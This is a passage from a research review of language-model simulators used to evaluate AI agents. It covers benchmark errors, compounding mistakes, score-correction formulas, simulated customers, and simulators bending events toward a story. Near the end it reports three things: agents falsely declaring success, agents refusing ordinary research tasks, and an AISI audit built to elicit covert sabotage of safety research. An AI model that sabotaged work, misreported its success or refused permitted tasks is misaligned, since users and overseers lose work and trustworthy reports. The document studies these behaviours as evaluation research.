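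Simulators sometimes made errors even when they had a correct copy of the state. In one sample, the state listed a task as "in progress", and the agent asked to mark it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already complete, Gemini 3.1 Pro invented an unfinished task that had to come first, and MiniMax-M2.7 could not find the task.

### How often the error is silent

The agent can see an invented refusal, but it could not see many of the other errors. When three or more fields changed and DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the wrong state, the model's response still matched the real one exactly in 50% to 64% of cases. A breakdown in the paper's appendix mostly gives higher shares, such as 58% to 90% for GLM-5 when three to six fields change, so the main figure may be too low.

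Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 made far fewer silent errors by this measure because their responses rarely matched at all. They often returned the message, such as "User reputation updated successfully", without the structured data around it. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models may be safer in a system that treats a mismatched response as a warning.

That advantage is doubtful. On calls that should fail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the correct response only 15% of the time but got the state right every time, so a mismatched response did not indicate a wrong state. A simulated test also has no correct response to compare with. An agent would probably interpret the bare message the same way as the structured one. If so, these two models' errors were often silent too.

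### What the benchmark's figures leave open

Exact matching understates how well the models would perform in many tests. In one sample, a call checks a one-time password and updates five fields, including the time of the check. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields but failed because the time it gave was about 34 seconds off. The exact time can't be derived from the state and the code, and in an invented world any plausible time would do.

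For six of the models, values of this kind appeared in 23% to 28% of the wrong states with three or more changes, so they account for at most about a quarter of these failures. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which includes another benchmark for simulators, handles the problem by requiring an exact match for the contents of a file that the agent wrote, but only a plausible value for a timestamp or a process number.

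The number of changes is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. In the original benchmark, accuracy recovered for several models at seven changes, and in the larger set it rose from 3–9% at six changes to 6–24% at seven. Liu and colleagues attribute the original recovery to calls that repeat one simple change. For example, blocking a holiday property for ten days adds ten nearly identical calendar entries. The models handled this well, but five unrelated changes in three different records are much harder.

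The original groups with more than seven changes were so small that a single sample could shift a model's score by 17 to 25 percentage points. The larger set has 100 samples for each number of changes, which makes the low accuracy at five or more changes more convincing.

The main experiments ran the models without their reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. An appendix repeats the original benchmark with reasoning switched on, and accuracy on state-changing calls was still only 19% to 24.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest model without reasoning, improved from 10% to 19%, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7%. The seven models are no longer the newest, and later ones may do better.

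A more basic limit is that EnvSimBench supplies the true state before every call, so a wrong answer to one sample never affects another. The benchmark measures how well a model works out and reports a single change, but it cannot measure drift over a long run, where the simulator has to build on its own earlier replies.

### Following a simulator through a whole run

The benchmark in *Qwen-AgentWorld* is closer to a real test because it supplies the true history and leaves the simulator to infer the state. Its 2,170 samples come from real runs in seven kinds of environment, such as command-line terminals and websites. The Qwen Team took the first turn, the last turn and three in between from each text-based run, then discarded some of the samples. An error on the first turn affects everything that follows, and on the last turn the simulator has the longest history to track.

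*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen et al., 2026) applied this method to GPT-5.6 Sol with a standard simulator prompt. A judge compared each response with the real one and scored, among other things, its consistency with itself and with earlier turns. Consistency varied with the kind of world, scoring 98.3 out of 100 for an employee-benefits system, 65.2 for a terminal and 44.8 for web pages. Because the history was correct in every case, these scores don't capture errors that build on one another.

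To include those, researchers have let an agent complete a whole task in a simulated copy of an existing environment and then repeated its actions in the original. If the copy was faithful, the same actions should succeed in both. The usual summary is a consistency ratio:

consistency ratio = success rate on replay / success rate when the agent works in the real environment

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested simulators they had trained on 40,000 or more recorded runs of each environment. In three text games with fixed rules, the two simulators had ratios between 88% and 98%, averaged over seven agents. In WebShop, a mock online store with varied search results, the averages were 67% and 76%. When the simulator started from real search results, its ratio with GPT-4o as the agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

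So a simulator can avoid drifting over a long run. But these simulators were trained on thousands of examples of the world they were copying, while the simulator in an agent test is usually a general-purpose model with written instructions. Consistency was also often lower with weaker agents such as GPT-4o-mini, whose actions were less like those in the training examples.

Long and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with a simulator that had instructions but no special training, and got much worse results. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, and SciWorld is one about school science experiments.

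| Where the actions took place | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Agent working in the real game | 93% | 85% |
| Agent working in the simulated game | 97% | 92.5% |
| Simulated run replayed in the real game | 3% | 45% |

The agent appeared to do better in the simulation than in the real game, yet almost none of its ALFWorld solutions worked. Long and colleagues traced one of these runs, in which the agent had to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table. At turn 17 it entered a "put" command in a form the real game does not accept. The real game would have replied that nothing happened, but the simulator reported that the box was on the table.

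From then on, the simulated world was coherent. The agent's hands appeared to be free, so it picked up the second box and placed it on the table, and the simulator declared the task complete. In the replay, the agent was still holding the first box at the end.

The 3% needs careful reading because a single misunderstood rule could account for much of the gap if it affected most of the tasks. In the run that Long and colleagues traced, the simulator's memory was fine, but it did not apply one of the game's rules about wording. Replay measures how faithfully a simulation reproduces a particular original. Many agent tests have no original, so the simulator instead has to stay consistent with its brief and its earlier replies.

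The ratio is also coarse because it compares only success rates, not individual turns. A run can drift and still count as consistent if its actions happen to work. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of 100% in ALFWorld because it succeeded in 7.69% of tasks both in the real game and on replay. Neither replay study measures how often a simulator contradicts itself.

Other fields that build simulated worlds also lack a settled measure of drift. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey that covers video and driving simulators, describes how drift is measured as poorly standardized. It recommends reporting long-run consistency separately from whether repeated runs give the same result. In the stockroom example, a simulator that answers every stock query with 12 is perfectly repeatable, but it is inconsistent because that answer is wrong after the shipment.

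Results from video simulators also suggest that single-step tests can miss problems that appear over longer sequences. *PAN* (2025) compared several video simulators over sequences of one to nine actions. All became less consistent as the sequences grew, and some with strong results on the first action had lost about two thirds of their consistency by the ninth. Text simulators might show the same pattern, but this is only an analogy because video is a different medium.

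### How small errors accumulate

Even a much better simulator than those in EnvSimBench could spoil many runs. If each step is correct with probability p, and errors on different steps are independent, then

P(no error in n steps) = pⁿ

An average OccuBench task takes about 16 tool calls. If the simulator is right on 98% of calls, about 28% of runs would contain at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). To keep 95% of runs free of errors, it would need to be right on about 99.7% of calls.

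| Accuracy per step | 16 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 72% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 85% | 74% | 37% |

The percentages in this table are illustrative. Putting the EnvSimBench results into the formula would be a mistake because three quarters of the benchmark's samples change the state, while a typical run may consist mostly of lookups. Liu and colleagues chose the samples that way to study difficult cases. Wang and colleagues made a similar calculation in 2024, raising their best figure of 59.9% to the tenth power to get less than 1%. That result describes a run in which all ten steps change the state.

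The mix of calls can matter as much as the length of the run. Suppose a simulator gets every lookup right and 92% of state changes. If 4 of the 16 calls in a run change the state, about 72% of runs are error-free. If 8 of them do, the share falls to 51%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, partly because some scenarios are harder to simulate than others. If half of all runs take place in an easy world where every step is correct, and half in a hard one with 96% accuracy per step, the overall accuracy per step is 98%. About 76% of 16-step runs are then free of error, compared with 72% if every step had an independent 2% chance of error, because the mistakes are concentrated in the hard world.

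One error can also lead to the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how language models carry out long tasks, describes an effect called self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. Asking the model to check its work did not fully solve this. Showing it only the most recent turns helped, but the study's task did not depend on older information. A simulator that dropped old turns could lose the reservation for order 118.

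Self-conditioning raises the error rate only after the first error. If the 98% refers to steps with a correct history, self-conditioning does not change the share of error-free runs, but the remaining runs collect several errors instead of one. If the 98% is an average over all steps, including those after a mistake, more than 72% of runs are error-free and the others are worse than the average suggests.

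Accuracy may also fall as the history grows, so figures measured on short runs may be too optimistic. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models update a simple counter at every step while also doing a small local task. Inserting extra blocks of text harmed the counter far more than the local task. These models were not simulating a world, but a Petri auditor's context also contains extra text, including its plans and the branches it has abandoned. The same paper notes that, in earlier research, reasoning mode removed self-conditioning. However, reasoning mode does not reliably prevent the first error, since in EnvSimBench it left at least three quarters of the state changes wrong even with a correct starting state.

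The number of errors is only a rough guide to the damage. Many errors concern details that don't affect the score, but in the ALFWorld run, one wrong reply at turn 17 turned a failure into a success, and every later reply was consistent with it.

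## How simulator errors change capability scores

A simulator error changes a capability score only when it changes whether the agent passes. A wrong reply may cause an agent to fail a task it would otherwise have done correctly. It may also let an agent pass when it would have failed, as in the ALFWorld run where the simulator accepted an invalid command. Liu and colleagues found that models get most state changes wrong, but their benchmark didn't test agents, so it couldn't measure the effect on scores. Hu and colleagues measured that effect by giving the same agents the same OccuBench tasks under different simulators.

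### OccuBench under three simulators

Each of OccuBench's 382 tasks has a list of requirements, and an automated grader checks the transcript against it. In one task, the agent has to deliver a package without letting the vehicle's battery, which starts at 28%, fall below 15%. Claude Opus 4.6 recharged before setting off and passed. DeepSeek V3.2 set off without recharging and arrived with 12.5%, so it failed even though it delivered the right package.

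With Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, 15 agents each completed between 53.4% and 79.6% of the tasks. Scores mostly rose where expected. GPT-5.2 went from 54.7% without reasoning to 82.2% at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Opus improved from 61.3% to 71.5% over three versions. This pattern would be unlikely if simulator errors had affected the scores much more than the agents' abilities did.

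The differences between industries are less certain. Hu and colleagues report that each model has different strengths, with Gemini 3.1 Pro best in education and Qwen 3.5 Plus best in commerce. But science, for example, has only 4 of the 100 scenarios, or about 16 tasks, so one wrong result changes a science score by about 6 points.

They then reran eight of the agents with two other simulators. The last column shows each agent's score under GPT-5.2 divided by its score under the default simulator.

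| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash (default) | Qwen 3.5 Plus | GPT-5.2 | Share kept under GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% | 47% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% | 36% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% | 38% |
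| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 47% |
| Average | 67.9% | 63.4% | 29.3% | 43% |

GPT-5.2 was the best agent under all three simulators, but agents did far worse in the worlds it simulated. Hu and colleagues conclude that a strong agent is not necessarily a strong simulator.

### Three runs that failed under GPT-5.2

To explain the low scores, the paper presents three tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed with the default simulator but failed with GPT-5.2 as the simulator. The paper argues that the agent's strategy was correct each time and the simulator broke the rules of the world, but the printed records make this less certain.

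In one emergency department task, the agent has to discharge a patient from Room 2, move a patient with suspected sepsis into the vacated room, and start treatment. The default simulator listed two rooms, both occupied, but GPT-5.2 as the simulator added two empty ones. The agent then discharged the first patient and put the second in Room 3, which the grader counted as a failure.

The extra rooms were clearly the simulator's mistake, but the agent also didn't follow the instruction to use the vacated room. In the default world, the agent could not have made its mistake because no other room was free.

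In another task, the agent has to hand an urgent support ticket to a database specialist in North America before a shift change. With the default simulator, it found Raj, a Tier 2 specialist. With GPT-5.2 as the simulator, the staff list contained only a Tier 3 manager, and the agent gave the ticket to the manager. Hu and colleagues say the simulator left out a colleague who was in the initial state.

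But the agent searched for staff at Tier 2 or above in the run that passed, and for Tier 3 or above in the run that failed. An ordinary database would also have left Raj out of the narrower search's results. Unless the printed query contains a mistake, the agent caused this failure.

In the remaining example, a customer asks to return a product with a damaged lithium battery. The customer received the order on November 10, 2023, and the order record gives a 30-day return window. The default simulator authorized the return. GPT-5.2 assumed the current date was in 2026 and refused the return because the window had expired. Hu and colleagues call this an invented rule because the task specification did not require a date check.

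A real returns system might well have refused the request too. The order record included the 30-day window under both simulators, and GPT-5.2 applied it. The problem is at least partly in the brief, which included a deadline that the simulator was meant to ignore.

So only the invented rooms are clearly a simulator error, and the agent contributed to that failure too. Three selected examples also cannot show what caused most of the 38.6-point drop in the average score.

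### Tasks built for one simulator

Part of the drop may come from how Hu and colleagues selected the tasks. Their software generated each task and had agents attempt it several times with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, both with and without a reference solution. It repaired some broken tasks, then discarded any tasks that agents always or never passed.

Every task that survived selection was therefore solvable in the world as Gemini 3 Flash simulates it. A task with an ambiguous brief stayed in only if Gemini's reading of the brief allowed a solution. The product-return task survived because Gemini 3 Flash ignored the deadline. If GPT-5.2 had been the simulator during selection, the software would probably have repaired or dropped that task, and other tasks might have taken its place.

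The average score fell by only 4.5 points when Qwen 3.5 Plus simulated the same tasks. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop under GPT-5.2, although Qwen may resolve ambiguities more like Gemini does. A cleaner experiment would select a set of tasks under each simulator and run every agent on every set under every simulator. Hu and colleagues recommend at least rechecking that tasks are solvable after changing the simulator.

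### How far the rankings can be trusted

Many users of a benchmark care less about exact scores than about which agent is better. The default simulator and Qwen 3.5 Plus rank eight agents similarly, putting 24 of the 28 possible pairs (85.7%) in the same order. Hu and colleagues take this as confirmation that a capable simulator gives reliable rankings. They add that the four disagreements involve mid-ranked agents with similar scores.

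That description fits only two of the four reversals. Under the default simulator, Qwen 3.5 Plus led DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.3 points, and Kimi K2.5 led GLM-5 by 1.5. The other two reversals overturned larger leads under that simulator, 7.3 points for Qwen 3.5 Plus over GLM-5 and 10.2 for Kimi K2.5 over MiniMax M2.7, the lowest-ranked agent.

The agreement rate is also a weak test of a simulator. By a count from the published scores, GPT-5.2 as the simulator ordered 21 of the 28 pairs the same way as the default simulator, reversed 6 and tied 1. Its order matched Qwen 3.5 Plus's on 23 pairs, one fewer than the 24 presented as evidence of reliability. Two random rankings would agree on about 14.

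GPT-5.2 ranks first among the agents in each comparison, which accounts for 7 of the agreements. Of the 21 pairs among the other seven agents, the default simulator orders 17 the same way as the Qwen 3.5 Plus simulator and 14 the same way as the GPT-5.2 simulator.

Some reversals would occur even with a perfect simulator. With 382 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the agents ranked second to fifth scored within 2.7 points of each other under the default simulator. Running the default simulator twice would show how many reversals come from chance alone.

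GPT-5.2 ranked first with all three simulators, so its top rank probably doesn't depend on the choice of simulator, but the order of the middle-ranked agents does. Agreement between simulators can't rule out a shared error, because two simulators that apply the same rule incorrectly would favour the same agents.

### Planned faults and accidental ones

Hu and colleagues also made the default simulator give faulty replies on purpose. They instructed it in its system prompt to produce two faults per run, each lasting for two consecutive tool calls before the tool works normally again. Explicit faults are visible errors, such as timeouts. Silent faults look like normal replies but have missing fields, shortened lists or outdated values.

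| Condition | Average score of nine agents |
|---|---|
| No faults | 67.5% |
| Explicit faults | 62.6% |
| Silent faults | 53.4% |
| A mixture of both | 54.4% |

An agent can detect a timeout and try again, but after a silent fault it has to notice that the data is wrong. It can't tell whether the evaluator planned the silent fault or the simulator made a mistake.

A planned fault that goes away on a retry tests whether the agent can recover, so the drop from 67.5% to 53.4% measures a real skill. But an accidental error may never go away. If a simulator keeps wrongly rejecting a customer's return as too late, the agent can retry ten times without success. The evaluator doesn't know about the error, so the failure counts as a lack of skill at processing returns.

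Even planned faults can affect agents unequally. In one task, the agent had to work out whether a 15-unit property earned enough to meet a loan condition, but a fault lasting two calls made the simulator return records for only 2 units. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the missing records and retried. Because it had made several calls at once, the fault had ended by then, and it received all 15 records and correctly calculated that the property narrowly failed the condition. Kimi K2.5 also retried, but its retry fell within the two faulty calls and returned the same 2 records.

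Kimi K2.5 then assumed that the other 13 units were like the 2 it had seen and concluded that the property passes easily. That was a bad assumption. But Opus never faced the choice, so the two runs don't show which agent handles missing data better.

### A formula for the distorted score

A simple formula describes how simulator errors affect a score. Suppose that a run deserves to pass if the agent would have passed in a world that followed the brief without error. Let p be the share of runs that deserve to pass, which is the agent's true success rate. Let β be the share of those runs that simulator errors turn into failures, and α the share of the remaining runs that errors turn into passes. The measured score m adds the deserved passes that survive to the undeserved ones:

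m = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

For example, suppose an agent's true success rate is p = 0.8, and the simulator wrongly fails 25% of the runs that should pass (β = 0.25) and wrongly passes 5% of the runs that should fail (α = 0.05). In 100 runs, 80 should pass and 60 of those do. One of the 20 that should fail also passes, so the score is 0.61. For a weaker agent with p = 0.6, 45 of the 60 runs that should pass do, and 2 of the 40 that should fail also pass, so the score is 0.47. The simulator's errors shrink the true gap of 20 points to 14.

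Rearranging the formula shows why:

m = α + p(1 − α − β)

If the error rates are the same for both agents, the measured difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by 1 − α − β, here 0.7. Their order stays the same as long as α + β is less than 1, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. If α + β equals 1, every agent scores α regardless of its ability.

The formula also shows that a measured score is too high when p is below α/(α + β), or about 17% in the example. Medical researchers have long used the same arithmetic for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. In the paper's example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overrates any model with a true accuracy below 75% and underrates any model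 above that. The paper is about judges, so using the formula for simulators is an extrapolation.

A more serious problem arises when the error rates differ between agents. Suppose α stays at 0.05, but β is 0.40 for the stronger agent and 0.10 for the weaker one.

| | True success (p) | β | Measured score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same β, stronger agent | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Same β, weaker agent | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
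| Different β, stronger agent | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Different β, weaker agent | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

A weaker agent could appear better than a stronger one if the stronger agent is more thorough, because every extra call gives the simulator another chance to make an error.

The OccuBench results suggest that β does vary. If the default scores were the true ones and no failures became passes under GPT-5.2, the last column of the OccuBench table would equal 1 − β. In that case, β would range from 47% for GPT-5.2 to 64% for Kimi K2.5, though these figures are rough because neither assumption is exactly right. The silent-fault results also suggest that β varies, since GPT-5.2 kept 88% of its fault-free score and Kimi K2.5 kept only 63%.

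In both experiments, the agent with the best original score lost the smallest share of it. Stronger agents may recover better from a wrong reply, which would work against the reversal in the example. But the pattern is not consistent among the lower-scoring agents. When GPT-5.2 was the simulator, MiniMax M2.7 kept 47% of its original score, more than the 39% that Gemini 3.1 Pro kept.

A value of 0.05 for α may be too low for many tests, because an undeserved pass also depends on the judge. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs where an agent declared success but the records of an executable environment showed that it had failed. In some parts of a customer-service benchmark, these false successes made up 45% to 48% of all failures. Five language models, tested with several prompts, were poor at detecting them. Even the best set-up would give a false success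 a higher suspicion score than a genuine one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

According to Advani, the judges relied on confident closing language rather than evidence that anything had changed. In a simulated test, the evaluator often has no better evidence unless there is a separate record of the state to score against. The simulator may also confirm an action that should have failed, and then even a careful judge would accept the run.

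### Estimating the error rates with an executable twin

To correct a score, an evaluator needs estimates of α and β. One way to get them is to build twins of some of the simulated tasks. A twin is an executable environment with the same tools, rules and starting state as the simulated task.

To compare a simulated tool with the real one, both have to start from exactly the same state. Otherwise, the simulated tool can fail just because it lacks a customer record that exists in the real system. To avoid this, *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use personal applications, reconstructs the state before each recorded call and loads it into the simulated tools. Any differences in the results then come from how the tools behave.

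Suppose the evaluator builds twins for 200 tasks and runs the agent on each task in both versions, with these invented results.

| | Passes in the simulation | Fails in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the twin | 120 | 40 |
| Fails in the twin | 2 | 38 |

The simulation turned 40 of 160 deserved passes into failures, so β is 0.25. It turned 2 of 40 deserved failures into passes, so α is 0.05. Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

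p = (m − α) / (1 − α − β)

If the agent scores 0.61 on the simulated benchmark, the corrected score is (0.61 − 0.05) / 0.7 = 0.80. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for LLM judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

The table assumes that an agent always gets the same result on the same task, which is rarely true. Suppose the simulator is perfect and the agent has an 80% chance of passing each task. If the agent is run separately in each version, 20% of the tasks it passes in the twin will fail in the simulation by chance, and 80% of the tasks it fails in the twin will pass in the simulation. The evaluator would estimate β = 0.2 and α = 0.8 even though the simulator makes no errors, and the correction would divide by zero.

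Running each task repeatedly avoids this problem. If an agent passes a task almost every time in the twin, nearly all of its failures in the simulation come from β, and if it almost never passes in the twin, nearly all of its simulated passes come from α.

Replay, the method behind the ALFWorld result, also removes the agent's randomness. It finds undeserved passes, and *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) uses it to count them in simulated text worlds. But it is of little use for finding undeserved failures, because an agent that received a false refusal will have changed its plan, and the new plan may fail in the twin too.

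The correction also makes a score less precise. If the benchmark has 382 simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues' confidence interval formula gives a corrected score of 80% plus or minus about 11 points. The 200 twin runs alone would give 80% plus or minus about 6 points. With error rates this high, the twins are more informative than the corrected simulation, provided they represent the whole benchmark.

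A better approach is to use both. The evaluator starts from the success rate in the twins and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference in simulated scores between the tasks with twins and the rest. In the example, if the agent scores 61% in simulation on the 200 tasks with twins and 58% on the others, the others are probably a little harder. A standard method would weight this 3-point difference by about a half, which lowers the estimate for the remaining tasks by 1.5 points, to 78.5%. When the simulator is poor, the weight approaches zero and the estimate approaches the success rate in the twins.

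Robotics researchers already combine real and simulated trials in this way. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs a small number of real trials, in randomly chosen situations, with simulations of the same situations, then uses the pairs to correct a much larger number of simulations. Choosing at random would be difficult for agent tests, because the tasks that are easiest to write as a program may also be the easiest to simulate. Error rates measured on a stockroom task may therefore underestimate the errors in a simulated nuclear reactor alert.

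Estimating α and β once and applying them to every agent saves work but can make a comparison worse. In the example where the order reversed, the average β is 0.25. Correcting both scores with that value gives 63% for the stronger agent and 73% for the weaker one, so the weaker agent's false lead grows from 7 points to 10. Correcting each score with that agent's own β recovers the true scores of 80% and 60%.

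*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same effect with real data. Two language models answered biology exam questions, and a third graded them. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that deficit to 33 points.

This happened because the grader was much worse at assessing Gemma 3 than Qwen 2.5. A perfect grader would have a 1 − α − β of 1, but the value was only 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Using separate error rates for each model in the same formula gave a difference close to zero, with an interval from about −64 to +53 points. Only the method that starts from the true labels got the direction right, and it overstated Gemma 3's lead at about 15 points. The evaluator therefore needs twin runs from every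 agent in an important comparison, and if 1 − α − β is close to zero, no correction will make the score reliable.

### When the simulated part is a person

The existing studies closest to a twin experiment concern simulated customers. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, ordinary code runs the shop's database and a language model plays the customer. Researchers can replace that model with a person and leave everything else the same.

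In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as an agent with both simulated and human customers on retail tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard or changing an order. They first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, and grouped the tasks by how many of the five runs succeeded. They then took three tasks from each of the six groups. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of these 18 tasks.

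The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with American participants, compared with a simulated average of 50% for the 18 tasks. The overall difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly canceled out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On moderately hard tasks, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people and 60% in simulation. The average absolute gap across the six difficulty groups was 15.1 percentage points.

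Chance may explain part of the result for the hardest tasks. A task that succeeds in 20% of simulated runs has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in that group were probably easier than they appeared. New simulated runs would have shown how much of the gap was not due to chance.

The same effect cannot easily explain the gap on the moderately hard tasks. Simulated success over all 115 retail tasks was 67.8%, so new runs of tasks from the 60% group would tend to score slightly higher and widen the gap. But with only three tasks in each group, one unusual task could account for much of the gap.

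The size of the error also varied with the customer's dialect. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. A single pair of error rates for the simulated customer would therefore be wrong for many real customers.

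Simulated customers also changed the apparent reason for failures. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers to the agent alone, but only 24.5% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it, and 62.2% of the failures with people were attributed to the customer alone. A success rate with people therefore depends on both the agent and the customers. An evaluator who wants to know only whether the agent can follow the shop's rules may prefer a customer who makes fewer mistakes.

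A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found that the agent scored higher with most simulated customers than with real people. It compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers were more cooperative and gave more information at the start. In one product return, the simulated customer finished in 3 turns, while the person took 8 and gave details only when asked.

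The choice of model for the customer also affects scores. Seshadri and colleagues found that the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another benchmark with simulated users, reports more reassuring results. Its researchers read 312 of the simulated user's replies and judged only 4 to be wrong. Scores also varied less between user models, although one success measure still rose from 39.2% with GPT-4.1 to 44.5% with GPT-5.

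These findings are compatible. A reviewer who reads one reply at a time checks whether a person might have written it. A simulated customer who gives every detail in the first message may pass that check on every reply and still make the whole task easier than it would be with most people.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a procedure much like the one with executable twins. Evaluators compare agents broadly with simulated customers, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every field and includes easy and hard ones. The evaluators then report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

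## How the simulator bends events towards a story

Narrative favoritism means settling open outcomes by what the story or the brief calls for instead of by the rules of the world. When the brief and the history leave an outcome open, such as how soon a manager replies to an email, the simulator has to choose one, and it has usually just read what the test is for. Its choice can make the agent's task easier without contradicting anything in the test world, as when a simulated customer gives every detail in the first message.

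### Success, plot and misbehaviour

In the stockroom, the agent needs the manager's approval to ship 5 pump seals. The brief doesn't specify how quickly the manager answers or how often they refuse.

A simulator that favours the agent's success has the manager approve within seconds, without asking why. If the brief says the customer later complains about a late delivery, a simulator that favours the plot has the manager reply just after the courier leaves, however early the agent asked. An auditor told to find out whether the agent breaks rules might put the manager on a long flight, have the customer's pump fail that evening, and let the ship tool accept the order without the manager's approval.

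All of these things happen in real stockrooms, so a single transcript can't establish favoritism. That takes a comparison in which the history stays the same and only the aim in the brief changes:

favoritism = P(outcome | history, brief with the aim) − P(outcome | history, brief without it)

Suppose the manager approves at once in 90% of runs when the brief says the order has to go out, and in 50% when that line is missing. The line then raises the rate of immediate approval by 40 percentage points. The evidence for the three directions is uneven.

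| Direction | In the stockroom | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the agent's success | Approval arrives exactly when the agent needs it | Indirect, mainly from simulated customers |
| Towards the plot in the brief | Approval always comes too late | Demonstrated in a story system trained to follow a plot, plausible in agent tests |
| Towards the misbehaviour under study | Nobody can approve, and the tool works anyway | Partly measured, by changing what an auditor is told or can read |

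### A drama that returns to its plot

Language-model story systems bend events towards a plot most openly, because their designers want them to. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *From Role-Play to Drama-Interaction*, trained a model to run interactive versions of *Harry Potter*, *Romeo and Juliet* and a detective story. The model plays every character and also acts as the drama manager. Its script for each scene includes a "plotline", a goal the characters should steer the player towards.

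In one example, the player asks a character called Peter what his favourite colour is. When the plotline is to help Peter read an invitation, he says it is red, then asks the player to focus and read the invitation. When the plotline is empty, he just says it is red. Because the player asks the same question both times, this is a small instance of the comparison in the formula.

For longer scenes, Wu and colleagues split the plotline into a series of short steps, which they call a narrative chain. For example, to get the player to explore a reading room, one friend looks for books, and another wants to do homework at the table and then finds a box under it. The model can guide the player less obtrusively with these small nudges than by repeating the same request. If a simulator steered this gently, the steering would be hard to spot in a transcript.

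Much of this pull towards the story came from training. Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn more than 80 of Andersen's fairy tales into scripts, with sample dialogues in which a character brings a distracted player back to the story. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated a model trained on all of this material clearly better at guiding players than one trained on a tenth of it. The study therefore doesn't show how strongly a general-purpose model would pull players towards the story without such training.

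Stories the model already knows can also pull events towards them. Wu and colleagues rewrote Voldemort, the villain of *Harry Potter*, as kind, warm and polite. When the player refused to give him the Philosopher's Stone, he offered a reward but still warned that opposing him would end badly. Wu and colleagues present the reply as a successful change of personality, but it still sounds like the familiar villain. This suggests that a well-known story can influence events even when the brief contradicts it.

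None of their five measures covers whether the model lets players succeed too easily. The closest evidence of favoritism towards success is Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulated customers are more cooperative than people. The ALFWorld simulator also helped its agent when it accepted an invalid command, but that may have been a mistake about the rule rather than favoritism. Nobody varied the brief in either case to test whether the simulator was helping because the task was supposed to succeed.

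### An auditor with orders to find misalignment

An auditor's brief often names the behaviour that would make the audit interesting. The UK AI Security Institute saw the effects of this when it tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up based on Petri in which the agent works as a research assistant inside an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor throughout.

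For comparison, Souly and colleagues included ordinary research goals, such as making a model better at mathematics. The agents sometimes refused to help with these too, partly because the auditor had changed the tasks. It turned the mathematics task into teaching models to solve homework problems rather than give teaching advice, and some agents objected to that.

The auditor was following its instructions, which gave it the ultimate goal of finding misalignment by getting the agent to sabotage the task without the user noticing. The agent therefore had to believe the task was against its interests, but not so strongly that it refused outright. A harmless mathematics task gives an agent no motive for sabotage, so the auditor supplied one.

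Souly and colleagues then ran the ordinary tasks without this pressure. They deleted the instruction and replaced the descriptions of what a misaligned agent would do with a note that the task was benign. Refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

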